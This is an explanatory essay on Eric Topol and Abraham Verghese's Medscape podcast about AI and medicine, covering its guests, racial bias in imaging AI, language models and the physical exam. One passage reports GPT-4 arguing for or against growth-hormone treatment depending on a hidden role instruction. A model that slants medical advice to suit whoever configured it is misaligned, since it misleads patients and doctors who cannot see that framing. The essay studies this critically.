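# "Medicine and the Machine": Eric Topol and Abraham Verghese's Medscape series on AI and medicine

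## What was "Medicine and the Machine", and who made it?

"Medicine and the Machine" was a podcast on medicine and artificial intelligence (AI) that ran from 26 June 2019 to 28 November 2023. Medscape, a news and reference website for doctors, published it. The hosts were Eric Topol, a cardiologist and then Medscape's editor-in-chief, and Abraham Verghese, a Stanford physician and novelist. They began with a shared hope that AI could take over enough of doctors' paperwork to give them more time and attention for patients. For most of 2020 and 2021, they discussed COVID-19 instead. They returned to AI in 2022, and discussed it more after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. ChatGPT let doctors try for themselves a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions and write.

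Medscape went online in 1995, and the health publisher WebMD bought it in 2001. It offers clinicians medical news, drug information and continuing education courses. Readers have to register, and most of the later episodes carried a notice that they were for US healthcare professionals only, so the series was largely doctors talking to other doctors. Even the guests who described their own serious illnesses tended to be physicians. One was David Fajgenbaum of the University of Pennsylvania, who is alive because of a repurposed drug. Another was the ophthalmologist who performs comedy as Dr Glaucomflecken, who had survived cancer twice and a cardiac arrest at 35.

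The series had about 80 episodes. Of the sixty released from October 2020 on, three-quarters lasted between 30 and 45 minutes. The shortest ran 22 minutes and the longest, with the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, just over an hour. In its episode notes, Medscape (2023) sent listeners to its website to read a full transcript and comment. There is no mention of video in the notes, and the series seems to have been audio only.

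### The two hosts

Topol ran cardiovascular medicine at the Cleveland Clinic from 1991 and founded a medical school there. He was one of the first researchers to question the heart safety of the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck later withdrew. In late 2006 he moved to California, where he founded what is now the Scripps Research Translational Institute, and he still sees patients. The British government commissioned him in 2018 to review how the National Health Service should prepare its staff for genomics, digital medicine and AI. By then he had written two books on technology and the future of medicine, and he was clearly not neutral on the subject.

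Medscape made Topol its editor-in-chief in January 2013 and credited him under that title up to the last episode. He has probably left the post since. *Eric J. Topol*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences biography that runs to 2025, mentions his Scripps positions and his newsletter but not Medscape. The same is true of Cameron's (2026) introduction to *Eric Topol*, a June 2026 interview for *Scientific American*.

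Verghese, a professor at Stanford and vice chair for the theory and practice of medicine there, came to the subject through bedside care. He is a leading figure in Stanford Medicine 25, a programme that teaches the physical exam, or how to examine a patient's body by looking, touching and listening. He calls the patient as represented in the computer record the "iPatient", which can get more attention than the person in the bed. He was the founding faculty director of a Stanford centre called Presence, and presence, meaning a doctor's undivided attention during a visit, is a large part of what he teaches. Scope, the medical school's blog, reported that at a Stanford symposium where Topol gave the keynote, Verghese said it was no use knowing a patient's genome if you had missed the outline of a cigarette packet in the shirt pocket.

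Medscape billed Verghese as a "master storyteller". His novel *The Covenant of Water* came out during the series' run, and in June 2023 Topol and the Stanford cardiologist Robert Harrington interviewed him about how he writes fiction.

Both men believe that listening to, examining and attending to the patient in person is central to good medicine, a view one can call bedside humanism. Looking to AI to rescue this kind of care was unusual in 2019.

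### The book behind the series

Topol had published that argument three months before the first episode, in *Deep Medicine* (2019). He argues there that doctors are too distracted and overwhelmed to connect with their patients, and that errors and misdiagnoses are common. He calls the result "shallow medicine". His remedy combines deep phenotyping, which means understanding one person through all the relevant data about them, including their genome, with deep learning, the pattern-finding technique behind most modern AI. It also includes deep empathy, which he thinks matters most.

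AI could make room for empathy by saving doctors time. Doctors spend much of a visit typing notes into the electronic health record. If software could listen to the conversation and draft the note (a product now called an AI scribe), and other software could do a first reading of the scans, the doctor would get hours back and could look at the patient again. Topol calls these hours the "gift of time", and getting rid of the typing "keyboard liberation". On 23 June 2019, three days before the series began, he told an audience that health care had lost its "care" and that AI was "our only shot to get it back, that I know of" (MPR News, 2019).

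He was more careful about the evidence than that line suggests. Health Populi's *Can AI Make Healthcare Human Again* (2019), a post on a health-policy blog, reports that he conceded at the end of the book that medical AI was long on tests of algorithms and "very short on real-world, clinical proof of effectiveness". In March 2019, the month the book came out, he told *Time* that AI in medicine "will always need human backup" (Park, *Cardiologist Eric Topol on How AI Can Bring Humanity Back to Medicine*, 2019).

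The argument's weakness is that the software doesn't determine how the saved time is used. A hospital that frees ten minutes per visit can let the doctor stay ten minutes longer, or it can book another patient. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), Topol restates the book's thesis almost unchanged, then warns that administrators could use the same tools to push more patients through in less time, which he says would be destructive. He argues that clinicians should stand together and bargain for longer visits. He had already made that case in *The New Yorker* in August 2019, and two months later he and Verghese devoted an episode to what a million American physicians could do if they organised.

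Verghese wrote a friendly foreword to *Deep Medicine*, though he expresses more worry in it than Topol does in the book. In the passages that Health Populi quotes, he writes that the new industrial age of AI, big data and robotics has "great potential to help, but also to harm", and that it could widen the gap between those who have much and those who have less. He grants that patients want their doctors to know them through their genomes and other data, but says they also want time, and a doctor who will acknowledge the place of the disease on the body itself, "not on a biopsy or an image or a report". He ends with the wish that doctors know what their patients live for and would die for.

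One can read that as agreement with Topol, as Verghese's own programme, Stanford Medicine 25, did at the time. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Gift of Physician Time* welcomed the book and denied that anyone had to choose between AI and the bedside. But saving doctors time only gives them an opportunity to examine patients, and the foreword is about whether they take it.

### From caregiving to COVID-19, and back to AI

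The first nine episodes, up to early 2020, stayed close to the book. Medscape (2019) presented the second, in July, as a conversation between the hosts about the "ritual and evolution" of the physical exam and its integration with technology. Danielle Ofri, a physician and writer at Bellevue Hospital in New York, was the guest on the next two episodes. Her first appearance was the third episode, although a notice on her *Medicine and the Machine podcast* page calls it the inaugural one. She and the hosts discussed whether AI could give clinicians more time, and in the following episode they asked whether the money spent on AI would do more good elsewhere. The second question is harder for Topol, since the money could also give clinicians more time if it were spent on hiring people.

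Two guests that autumn had little to do with machines. The notes for Medicine and the Machine (2019) quote Arthur Kleinman, a Harvard psychiatrist and anthropologist, on the need to return to an idea of health care in which caregiving is crucial and doctors take part in it. They also quote the Stanford psychologist Alia Crum, who said that removing warmth and competence from the encounter in her team's study "took away the entire benefit". If she is right, attention is part of the treatment, and patients lose some of the benefit when a health system squeezes it out. On 2 January 2020 the hosts combined these themes in an episode on the loss of humanity in medicine and on how AI might, in the summary from Medicine and the Machine (2020), "bring time and presence back to patient care".

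After the pandemic arrived, nine of the next twelve episodes were about COVID-19, judging by their titles. The early ones featured hospital doctors. A Stanford hospitalist discussed what they wished they had known two weeks earlier, and an intensive-care doctor discussed saving as many people as possible. Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious-disease scientist, followed that summer. An episode on AI for eye disease and another on touch and "a true exam" were almost the only ones in those months on the series' original subject.

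The next thirty episodes, from October 2020 to November 2021, were similar. About twenty dealt with the virus, the vaccines or the public response, and only two were plainly about AI. Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general, talked about keeping up social connections in a pandemic. Tom Frieden, who had led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, discussed the agency's performance, and the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez described the deaths the antiscience movement had caused. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, explained how science and policy should fit together.

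Topol took part in these events as well as interviewing people about them. In August 2020 he published an open letter on Medscape to Stephen Hahn, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, accusing him of authorising COVID-19 treatments without adequate evidence and telling him to correct the record or resign. For Topol as an editor, this dispute was more urgent than note-taking software.

At some point Medscape rewrote its description of the series to match, dropping any mention of AI. In the original description, the hosts discussed "the power and pitfalls of artificial intelligence" and how it would change medicine. In the later one, they interview experts on "the hottest topics in healthcare", from COVID-19 to the social causes of ill health to "bringing humanity back to medicine". Because it mentions COVID-19, the new description must date from 2020 or later. At least one podcast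 directory still showed the old one beside the final episodes.

The series returned to AI in June 2022 in an episode with Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind. In the last four months of that year, Medscape (2022) was still releasing episodes on the pandemic, covering new variants and how to clean indoor air. The series focused more on AI in 2023, when four of the twelve episodes dealt directly with AI in medicine and a fifth featured Hannah Fry, a mathematician who had written a book on being human in the age of the machine. The rest covered topics as varied as hospital care at home, the polio epidemic that gave rise to intensive care, and academics who spread misinformation.

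### Who asked the questions

The title page, so to speak, had two names on it throughout. The individual episodes often had one. These are the interviews on AI or close to it from the end of 2020 on, with the hosts whom Medscape credited in its notes:

| Date | Guest | Credited host |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Melanie Mitchell, AI researcher | none named |
| October 2021 | Kai-Fu Lee, computer scientist and investor | Topol |
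| June 2022 | Demis Hassabis, DeepMind | Topol |
| July 2022 | Judy Gichoya, radiologist, Emory University | Topol and Verghese |
| January 2023 | Hannah Fry, mathematician, University College London | Topol and Verghese |
| February 2023 | Aaron Neinstein, digital health lead, UC San Francisco | Topol |
| June 2023 | Isaac Kohane, biomedical informatics, Harvard | Topol |
| July 2023 | Robert Wachter, chair of medicine, UC San Francisco | Topol and Verghese |
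| October 2023 | Adam Rodman, physician and historian, Harvard | Topol |

Verghese has a credit on three of the nine, and on only one of the four interviews about AI in medicine that followed ChatGPT's release. That one, with Wachter, was partly about Wachter's own bout of COVID-19. Readers will learn very little from the series about Verghese's views on large language models. His views on AI come mainly from 2019 and the first weeks of 2020, when the discussion was mostly about image recognition and speech transcription.

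According to Medscape's full credits, Topol hosted nine of the last twenty episodes of *Medicine and the Machine* alone and nine with Verghese. Verghese hosted one alone, about long COVID, and was the guest on the remaining one. Five of Topol's nine solo interviews weren't about AI, and he had also talked to Tufekci, Frieden and Osterholm without Verghese during the pandemic. Verghese had a long novel to finish and promote, and a busy schedule would explain the pattern about as well as a difference of opinion, so it would be a mistake to infer a quarrel.

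### The end of the series, and *Ground Truths*

The last episode appeared on 28 November 2023. Topol, again hosting without Verghese, spoke to Gavin Francis, a Scottish general practitioner and author of a book on the lost art of convalescence. In its note, Medscape calls Francis the "final" guest but gives no reason for ending the series.

Topol had already started another podcast when the Medscape series ended. He launched *Ground Truths*, named after his newsletter, on 5 May 2023 and ran both programmes for almost seven months. Ten days after the Medscape series ended, he published a *Ground Truths* conversation with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about language models in medicine. He hosts the podcast alone, puts full videos of the interviews on YouTube, and lets anyone read or listen for free. By late October 2026, the directory entry for *Ground Truths* (Topol, 2023)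 listed 98 episodes, more than the Medscape series ever reached. *Jo Chikwe* (Topol, 2026), a mid-November interview with a heart surgeon before a live audience, gives the number of subscribers as more than 217,000. Some guests from the Medscape series have also appeared on *Ground Truths*, including Wachter, who discussed his book *A Giant Leap*.

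## What did the guests say about AI, and how has it held up?

Medscape's public notes to most of the AI interviews are only a sentence or two long, and the conversations themselves are in transcripts on its website. Other organisations wrote up two of the interviews, one with the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and one with Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI. Only the account of Mitchell's interview includes the hosts' replies.

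### Is AI worth the money?

In two episodes, on 22 August and 4 September 2019, Danielle Ofri raised an objection to Topol's argument that is still hard to answer. Medscape titled the second "Spend Money on AI or Just Give Doctors More Time?" Hiring gives doctors time directly, whereas software saves time only if it works and doctors use it. Medscape's notes don't record how Topol or Verghese answered her.

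Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, appeared in February 2020 and described AI as an aid to human work. Her later remarks suggest a reason to buy it besides saving time. In Stanford HAI's *Health Care's AI Future*, a report on a discussion between Li and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, she says AI could directly address deaths from medical error, for example by monitoring procedures and care at home and by helping to triage patients. The report gives a figure of 250,000 such deaths a year in the United States. Other researchers' estimates are far lower, but her point doesn't depend on the exact number. Software monitoring an operation might catch a step the surgeon skipped, a mistake that longer appointments would do little to address.

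Breast screening offers the best evidence for her view. Topol (2026) describes the largest randomised trial in medical AI, which compared radiologists working with and without AI in more than 100,000 women. Those using AI found about 30 percent more breast cancers and 25 percent more invasive tumours. Some tumours would never have caused trouble, so finding more of them doesn't necessarily save more lives, but the rise in invasive ones is encouraging. Ofri's alternative, more time for each doctor, probably wouldn't have produced the same result.

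Her question is still open for health systems as a whole. In 2025 the Harvard informatics researcher Isaac Kohane, a later guest on the Medscape series, took part in the finale of *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, a podcast hosted by Microsoft Research's president, Peter Lee. Kohane said the gains were going to individual doctors and that health systems had trouble turning them into better health for patients. He gave the example of a patient who gets a heart transplant, goes home without blood thinners and has a stroke, which better software in the operating theatre wouldn't have prevented. He knew of an emergency department that had raised its throughput by using AI to put the sickest patients in the right queue. But the journalist Carey Goldberg, who wrote a book on medical AI with Kohane and Lee, said she wasn't yet aware of any sign that AI was shortening patients' journeys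 or making physicians more efficient.

### Can AI work without human oversight?

Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute and Portland State University, took up this question in December 2020 and stressed that machines were far from having even a toddler's knowledge of the world. The Computing Research Association's *CCC Council Member Melanie Mitchell on if AI can Exist in Medicine* (2021) gives the technical argument that AI had become good at narrow tasks, but to work alone in medicine it would need transfer learning, the ability to carry knowledge and skills from one task to another. Topol added that deep learning needed large amounts of annotated data, such as scans that an expert has labelled, and that health care was seriously short of it.

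Verghese said that a machine's lack of human feeling can help it predict when a patient will die. A doctor may consider the patient's will to live, or simply hope, and so get the answer wrong. Mitchell replied, in effect, that doctors and machines both have biases and could do better together than either would alone. She was optimistic about the next ten years and expected AI mostly to assist physicians. There was already an exception, a system that could diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on its own.

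Her technical objection has held up poorly. Large language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, and one model can work on a kidney problem and then an insurance letter without retraining. A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, and summarised in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, shows how far this has gone. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They started with incomplete information and had to ask questions, order tests and decide on a diagnosis, which is much closer to a doctor's job than a multiple-choice exam is. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint, describes a similar, earlier test of the system in which a second AI model held the case file and gave out a finding only when the doctor or the system asked for it.

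In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the physicians on 36 percent. The preprint had reported a wider gap, about 80 percent against 20, but its physicians had worked without textbooks or other aids, while those in the *Science* study had reference materials. The *Science* study also included more typical emergency cases, which the preprint had not, and the system was right on 80 percent of these and the physicians on 47 percent. Those cases address the objection that the journal prints puzzles and that a generalist would send such patients to a specialist.

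These large differences make it hard to maintain that machines know too little to diagnose, but they don't settle whether a machine should work unsupervised. Simulated patients don't forget to mention a drug or understate how much they drink. The case file already contains a doctor's physical exam findings, so the test doesn't measure the ability to examine a patient. It also involves no treatment and no harm from unnecessary procedures such as biopsies. The comparison is between doctors and AI, while Mitchell's claim was about the two working together. GeriPal's *AI and Healthcare*, the notes to a podcast episode, mentions a *New England Journal* case in which the clinician Gurpreet Dhaliwal beat an AI. One case with a famously good diagnostician is little evidence about the average doctor.

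Hospitals have also found it hard to supervise a tool when nobody can follow its reasoning. Medicine@Brown's *Doc Machine* (2025) describes how Brown Emergency Medicine tried an algorithm meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The department never used it to direct care. Jared Anderson, its director of informatics, saw no compelling reason to think it better than traditional screening, and when staff tried to interpret its decisions, "it didn't make a lot of sense". The algorithm has since been overhauled, and users are now advised to train it on their local population, which takes staff and offsets some of the time AI is supposed to save.

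### What can AI discover?

In October 2021 Topol interviewed Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor, about what Medscape called the next twenty years of progress in AI. *It Takes a Planet*, which the two had published together in 2019, proposed forecasting a person's health from the records of similar patients around the world. In principle, this would mean finding the people who most resemble the patient, looking at which treatments they had and how they fared, and using the results to advise the patient. Doctors already do this informally, but only with the patients they remember.

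Dean had described a way of doing something similar two months earlier. According to *The future of EHRs* in Becker's Hospital Review, he said Google was borrowing a method from language models, which predict the next word from the text before it. A medical record can also be treated as a sequence, with visits, tests and prescriptions in place of words. Given the start of a record, the model predicts the next event or answers a broader question, such as whether the patient will develop diabetes within twelve months. Dean said a model that used every past medical decision to inform every future one would be complicated to build, but that it was a "good north star".

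Peter Lee described much the same idea in the Microsoft Research finale in 2025. He imagined asking how the 500 people most similar to a patient were diagnosed and treated, and how they fared. He thought the technical means would be there, but the idea was still in the future six years after Topol and Kai-Fu Lee proposed it. Smaller versions exist. Kohane said colleagues at Clalit, an Israeli health service, were using patients' overall trajectories to work out whom to see the following week.

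Choosing whom to see is an easier problem than choosing a treatment, because doctors don't assign treatments at random. If they give a strong drug mainly to the sickest patients, the records will show that people who took it did badly, and a model that simply copies that pattern will advise against a drug that works. More records won't remove that error. Building a worldwide database would also require persuading countries and patients to share some of the most private data there is.

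Topol's interview with Demis Hassabis appeared on 15 June 2022. Medscape (2022) summarised its subject as harnessing AI's potential in health and medicine. Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind, had built AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Isomorphic Labs' *A breakthrough unfolds* (2022) describes this as a challenge that had stood for 50 years. Hassabis set up Isomorphic to turn the breakthrough into drugs. A protein's shape helps chemists see where a drug might attach, but they can't tell from the shape whether the drug will be safe or help the patient.

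Hassabis has acknowledged this, calling AlphaFold only one small part of drug discovery in an interview with Dunn, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic*. He has also said that an end to disease may be within reach in the next decade or so, which seems optimistic given that a single drug can spend years in trials. Topol shares some of the enthusiasm. In Microsoft Research's *How AI will accelerate biomedical research and discovery*, he discusses the possibility of a "virtual cell", a computer model of a living cell, and the use of AI to prevent major diseases. Although this has little to do with bedside care, it could help patients more than an extra ten minutes with a doctor if it works.

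### Is it fair?

The guest on 27 July 2022 was Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, who talked to both hosts about an AI model that could identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, with accuracy that Medscape called "stunning". For *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues had trained standard deep-learning models on public and private collections of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, using patients' self-reported race.

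They scored the models by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model will rank a randomly chosen patient from a group above a randomly chosen patient from outside it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, even on images from hospitals whose data they hadn't trained on. Clinical experts often can't tell from the same kinds of image whether a patient belongs to the group.

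The team then tested whether the models were relying on body size, or on diseases more common in one group. Body-mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the distribution of disease scored 0.61. Breast density, the obvious candidate in mammograms, also scored 0.61. The models could still predict race after the researchers cropped the images, added noise and filtered out detail, and nobody could identify which features they were using.

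This evidence contradicts the common reassurance that a system can't discriminate by race if nobody tells it the patient's race, though it doesn't show that a diagnostic model has harmed anyone. Suppose doctors have missed a disease more often in Black patients, and a hospital trains a model on those doctors' reports. The model could learn from the images themselves to miss the disease more often in Black patients too, and a radiologist checking its work wouldn't see why. Deleting race from the database won't help, so the practical answer is to measure a model's errors separately for each group before using it.

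The episode with Mitchell had covered a case of real harm. A study published in *Science* in October 2019 examined an algorithm from the health company Optum that assigned patients risk scores. According to the Computing Research Association, the algorithm relied largely on bills and insurance claims. Black patients had used less medical care than white patients, so the algorithm gave them low risk scores for many chronic conditions although their risk wasn't lower. The designers had used spending on a patient to measure how ill the patient was, and they could choose a better measure. The X-ray problem is harder because there is no such choice to correct.

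### What did large language models change?

Aaron Neinstein, who led digital health at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), was the first guest to discuss ChatGPT and similar models at length, on 21 February 2023. In its summary, Medscape wrote that they offered physicians "the chance to do what they went to medical school for", which is to connect with patients and help them get well. This is Topol's "gift of time" argument applied to a newer technology. In Healthcare Innovation's *How UCSF Physician Execs Are Thinking About ChatGPT* (2023), Neinstein recalls thinking, when he first used GPT, that the world would never be the same.

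The tone had changed by 27 June, when Kohane was the guest. "Information pollution is just the beginning," Medscape (2023) wrote in its note, warning of an uncomfortable ride. "Information pollution" usually means a flood of false or worthless text that makes sound information harder to find. Yet Kohane had received early access to GPT-4 from Peter Lee, and their book with Goldberg, published that April, was very optimistic about it.

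Two years later, Kohane was more concerned about what values the models were expressing than about hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In an earlier episode of the Microsoft Research podcast, he said he thought hallucinations were becoming rarer, and that doctors mostly used the models to jog their own thinking and then judged the answers independently. Peter Lee had just said that the newer reasoning models were hallucinating more than simpler ones.

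Kohane and his colleagues had given GPT-4 the case of a boy who was short, but not abnormally so, with growth hormone at the low end and otherwise unremarkable tests. They told the model it was a paediatric endocrinologist and asked whether the boy should have growth hormone. It gave a good argument for treatment. In a separate session they said it worked for the insurance company, and it gave what Kohane considered a better argument against treatment. The treatment costs tens of thousands of dollars a year and adds perhaps a couple of inches of height.

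This seems to me more serious than pollution, because checking the facts won't reveal it. Both answers were competent, and they differed because of one line of instruction. A company that supplies a medical chatbot can write such a line where neither doctor nor patient will see it.

Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at UCSF, was the guest on 25 July 2023. Medscape's *Bob Wachter's Viral Tweet and Thoughts on AI in Medicine* includes a note about his COVID-19 but does not describe his thoughts on AI. GeriPal reports that he was undecided between AI's promise and its peril in April 2024 and has since come down firmly on the side of promise.

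Even so, his account of the dangers is one of the best. In Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor, the Trust Gap* (2026), he observes that people trust a "who" more than a "what", and that AI is the first "what" to behave like a "who". For the foreseeable future, doctors will have tools that are accurate enough to be useful but still need checking, and people are bad at staying alert to a machine that has been right the last hundred times. The first time his interviewer, the Stanford cardiologist Euan Ashley, used an AI scribe in clinic, the note was so well written that his attention drifted, and he was three words past a drug the patient wasn't taking before he noticed the mistake.

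Asked how to keep people vigilant, Wachter said he had almost no ideas, but he suggested that doctors could commit to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's. Hospitals could also plant deliberate errors, as airport security inserts pictures of guns into its scans, provided they made sure none reached a patient. In the long run he expects a second AI to check the first. This is quite different from Mitchell's partnership, in which the human and the AI make up for each other's faults. If the human stops paying attention, the two together do no better than the software would alone.

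Wachter notes that a patient may have fifty facts to report without knowing which matter, and can't recognise a ridiculous answer the way a doctor can. He wants tools for patients that ask questions back, as doctors do, and thinks the general chatbots that millions now use for their symptoms aren't quite ready. MAI-DxO is a step in that direction because it asks questions before answering, though the replies came from case files, which provide much better information than patients do.

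In the series' last interview on AI, on 2 October 2023, Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician and historian of medicine, urged physicians to shape the technology themselves. The history of the electronic health record supports his position. As Wachter tells it in the Stanford Medicine interview, hospitals found that they could use the record to prompt doctors to enter whatever produced a better bill, which turned doctors into expensive, grumpy data-entry clerks. Hospitals then gave patients a button for messaging the doctor and access to their test results, but no help understanding them. Doctors ended up with two hours of work at home in the evening. Nobody planned this, and Wachter admits that he didn't foresee it either.

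Individual doctors are already shaping AI in the sense that they use it. Kohane was struck that the person in charge of AI at one health system regulated it tightly there but consulted it on her own phone. Goldberg found it maddening that doctors used AI to improve their care while their institutions set no new norms. Doctors' individual use of AI doesn't set policy, and Rodman's advice probably requires the kind of collective action that Topol and Verghese called for in 2019.

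### Which risks did the series cover?

The series treated bias most concretely, drawing on a named algorithm and a published study. Mitchell's interview touched on error, Kohane's on misinformation, and Rodman's on the profession's loss of control over its own tools. None of Medscape's notes to the AI interviews mention loss of control over AI itself, meaning systems that people can no longer correct or stop. The notes are short and could have left out a passing exchange with Hassabis or Kohane, but Medscape never presented an episode as being about this risk.

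Among the guests' later remarks, the closest to this is a proposal Kohane made in the Microsoft Research finale. He complained that specialists argue over a child in intensive care, each defending a different organ. He wanted an authoritative "quarterback" whose only job was to look after the patient, and who would hear the specialists and then decide. He could imagine an AI leading a care team in that role. A hospital that appointed one would need to decide who could overrule it. Wachter's point about vigilance would apply with more force, since the doctors would be checking a system that had the final word.

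## Where did Topol and Verghese differ on the bedside?

Topol and Verghese met in 2010 on a panel at a Scripps Health conference, where Verghese was supposed to argue for human touch and Topol for technology. Topol (2016) recalls that the "showdown" never came because each of them valued both. They talked about pocket ultrasound, a hand-held scanner that shows the heart beating. It was new at the time, but Verghese had already started using it.

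Topol thinks the scanner can make a visit more intimate. As with a stethoscope, the doctor has to touch the patient to use it, but the patient can also watch the screen and talk about it. After a formal heart scan, patients wait days for the findings and never see the images. When Topol praised an essay of Verghese's on Twitter in October 2016, Verghese replied that the two of them had "shared core values," though people often assumed that they disagreed and that he was a Luddite.

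They began the series from there with an episode called "We Need to Be More Human", and they held a public conversation at the Exponential Medicine conference that November. In January 2020 they returned to time and presence in a Medicine and the Machine episode on the "greatest gift" AI could give. Both men blame the electronic health record for much of the loss. According to Garvey's *AI cannot—and must not—replace the physician's caring touch*, Verghese told the American Medical Association (AMA) that doctors spend up to two hours entering data for every hour with patients, which makes them "the highest paid clerical workers in the world".

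They differ on what would bring presence back. Topol starts with the doctor's time, and Verghese with the patient's body.

### Topol's argument from time

In his 2026 essay, Topol gives the gift-of-time argument in its fullest form. Besides drafting the note, software books tests and follow-up visits, seeks the insurer's approval, codes the bill and later reminds the patient to check their blood pressure. The time this saves is "the starting point" for a deeper conversation and a careful physical exam, so he calls the administrative use of AI "humanistic". Doctors can't spend that time on patients if employers take it back, so he calls on doctors to organise.

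The exam comes last in this argument, as something doctors will do once they have time. Topol doesn't think doctors can do without it. In 2018 he told a Stanford audience, "There's no sensor and there's no data that's going to replace the human touch" (Hansen, 2018, *Symposium discusses promise and pitfalls of technology in medicine*). But he is happy to change what the exam includes. In his clinic he records each patient's heart rhythm with a smartphone, goes over the tracing with them on the spot and emails it to them when he can.

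The argument originally had machines handling data and people handling feelings. Lantos, in *Empathy in the Age of AI*, writes that thoughtful physicians commonly assumed this before large language models, and gives *Deep Medicine* as an example. Topol has since given up part of this view. "I had not considered that empathy could be facilitated by machines," he writes in the 2026 essay, where he cites a review in which patients mostly found chatbots' messages more empathetic than clinicians'. He had taken up the subject by October 2023, in his *Lancet* article *Machines and empathy in medicine*.

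He still says that AI isn't empathetic, but he claims that it can choose words that make people feel understood, and that feeling understood helps patients get better. He therefore predicts that AI will coach doctors. It might review the record of a visit and ask the doctor, "Why did you interrupt Mrs. Jones after nine seconds?" He wouldn't be surprised if such coaching became an annual condition of keeping a licence, and he expects many clinicians to bristle.

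This is a bigger change than Topol suggests. In 2019 AI was supposed to give doctors time alone with patients, and now it is also used to monitor their conversations and rate the doctor's manner. If software can supply kind words, he also needs another reason for doctors to spend the freed time with patients. Touch is the obvious candidate, since a chatbot can't physically examine anyone, and that brings him closer to Verghese.

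### Verghese's argument from touch

Verghese described the iPatient in a *New England Journal of Medicine* essay at the end of 2008. Wachter quotes it at length in a 2009 blog post for the Society of Hospital Medicine, *Can the Physical Examination Save Us From the Technology-Induced Dehumanization of Medicine?* In the essay, doctors follow the iPatient's blood counts "like a Dow Jones Index" and discuss them in a room full of computers, while the real patients "keep the beds warm".

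Verghese's remedy is the physical exam, partly for reasons that have little to do with diagnosis. In *The Value of the Physical Examination in Modern Medicine*, a chapter of a standard textbook, Verghese and McGee (2025) ask the reader to watch a first appointment as an ethnographer would. Two strangers meet in an oddly furnished room. One may be wearing a "white shamanistic garment", and the other undresses and allows touching that anywhere else could be assault. Verghese and McGee conclude that the appointment is a ritual which, like a wedding or a baptism, marks a transition, as the patient goes from coping alone to seeking help and places trust in the doctor.

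The exam also locates the illness on the patient's own body, whereas most people don't recognize themselves in a scan. Verghese told the AMA that a doctor should feel the abdomen after surgery both to check for an abscess and because the patient expects it, and a clear CT scan doesn't give the same reassurance. Patients can feel let down when a doctor places the stethoscope over their shirt, and Verghese and McGee think a clumsy exam may do harm.

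*In praise of the physical examination*, a 2009 editorial by Verghese and Horwitz subtitled "It provides reason and ritual," gives five reasons for the exam, and ritual is only one of them. The exam is the only way to diagnose some diseases, such as Parkinson's. It makes other diagnoses more or less likely, so that doctors order better tests, and it finds illnesses nobody was looking for. Skipping it also causes errors.

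Verghese still saw a role for AI in patient care. Stanford Medicine 25's *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Patient Care* summarises a January 2018 *JAMA* essay he wrote with his Stanford colleagues Nigam Shah and Robert Harrington. They wanted a partnership in which "the machine predicts" and "the human explains and decides on action". They also thought that more time with patients might improve care and let doctors record more of what they see. Topol made a similar argument about the "gift of time" in his book more than a year later.

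In a second *JAMA* essay that December, Verghese and Sonoo Thadaney Israni of the Presence centre asked how AI could protect doctors' capacity for empathy and care. *Can artificial intelligence help doctors with the human side of medicine?* (Hansen, 2018) reports an interview about the essay in which Verghese imagined software that would use social media and notes of past visits to tell the doctor what matters to a patient and who is close to them. He hoped doctors would walk in better prepared to connect. The proposal is strange coming from the critic of the iPatient, since it would give the doctor one more portrait to read on a screen before meeting the person, and some patients would dislike a doctor who had gone through their posts.

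A newer argument from Verghese's teaching programme treats the physical exam as a source of data for AI. *In the Age of AI, Bedside Physical Exam Skills Matter More* (Paulsen, 2026) quotes the cardiologist Jason Ryan, who points out that a doctor who misses a crackle and reports clear lungs will get bad advice from the software. This is true as long as the software relies on what doctors report, but it is an argument for accurate findings, and a good enough electronic stethoscope would provide those without any ritual. Paulsen also quotes four Stanford doctors who fear that the iPatient could become an even more abstract "AI-Patient", with trainees spending still more time at the computer. The article's quotes from Verghese himself come from the AMA address, so they add nothing on language models.

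### What happens when doctors skip the exam?

Verghese's warning about skipped exams rests largely on one study, *Inadequacies of Physical Examination as a Cause of Medical Errors* (Verghese, Charlton and colleagues, 2015). Between February and June 2011, the team sent out an eleven-question survey by email and social media, asking doctors for cases in which a failure in the physical exam had led to trouble. According to Stanford Health Care's *The Importance of the Physical Exam*, 5,000 doctors received the survey. The researchers kept 208 cases.

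In 63 percent of the cases, nobody had done the relevant exam. In 14 percent the doctor found the sign but misread it, and in 11 percent the doctor missed the sign or didn't look for it. The diagnosis came late or not at all in 76 percent of the cases, and 18 percent of the patients had treatment they didn't need. Most often, two doctors had missed the finding before someone caught it. One patient with chest pain had a coronary angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, before anyone noticed the shingles rash. The full list in Stanford Medicine 25's *Medical Errors and Adverse Events from a Missed or Inadequate Physical Exam* (2016) includes a gunshot wound overlooked in an emergency room and a twin pregnancy missed before a hysterectomy.

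These stories are alarming, but they don't show how common such errors are. The doctors chose to respond and picked their own cases, probably the memorable ones, and nobody counted the exams that went well. The survey also covered only failures of the exam, so it didn't measure how often a needless exam raises a false alarm or how often a scan catches what a good examiner missed. Verghese and McGee describe the evidence as "physician-reported anecdotes", and Stanford Medicine 25 concedes that nobody has studied how much improving exam skills would help.

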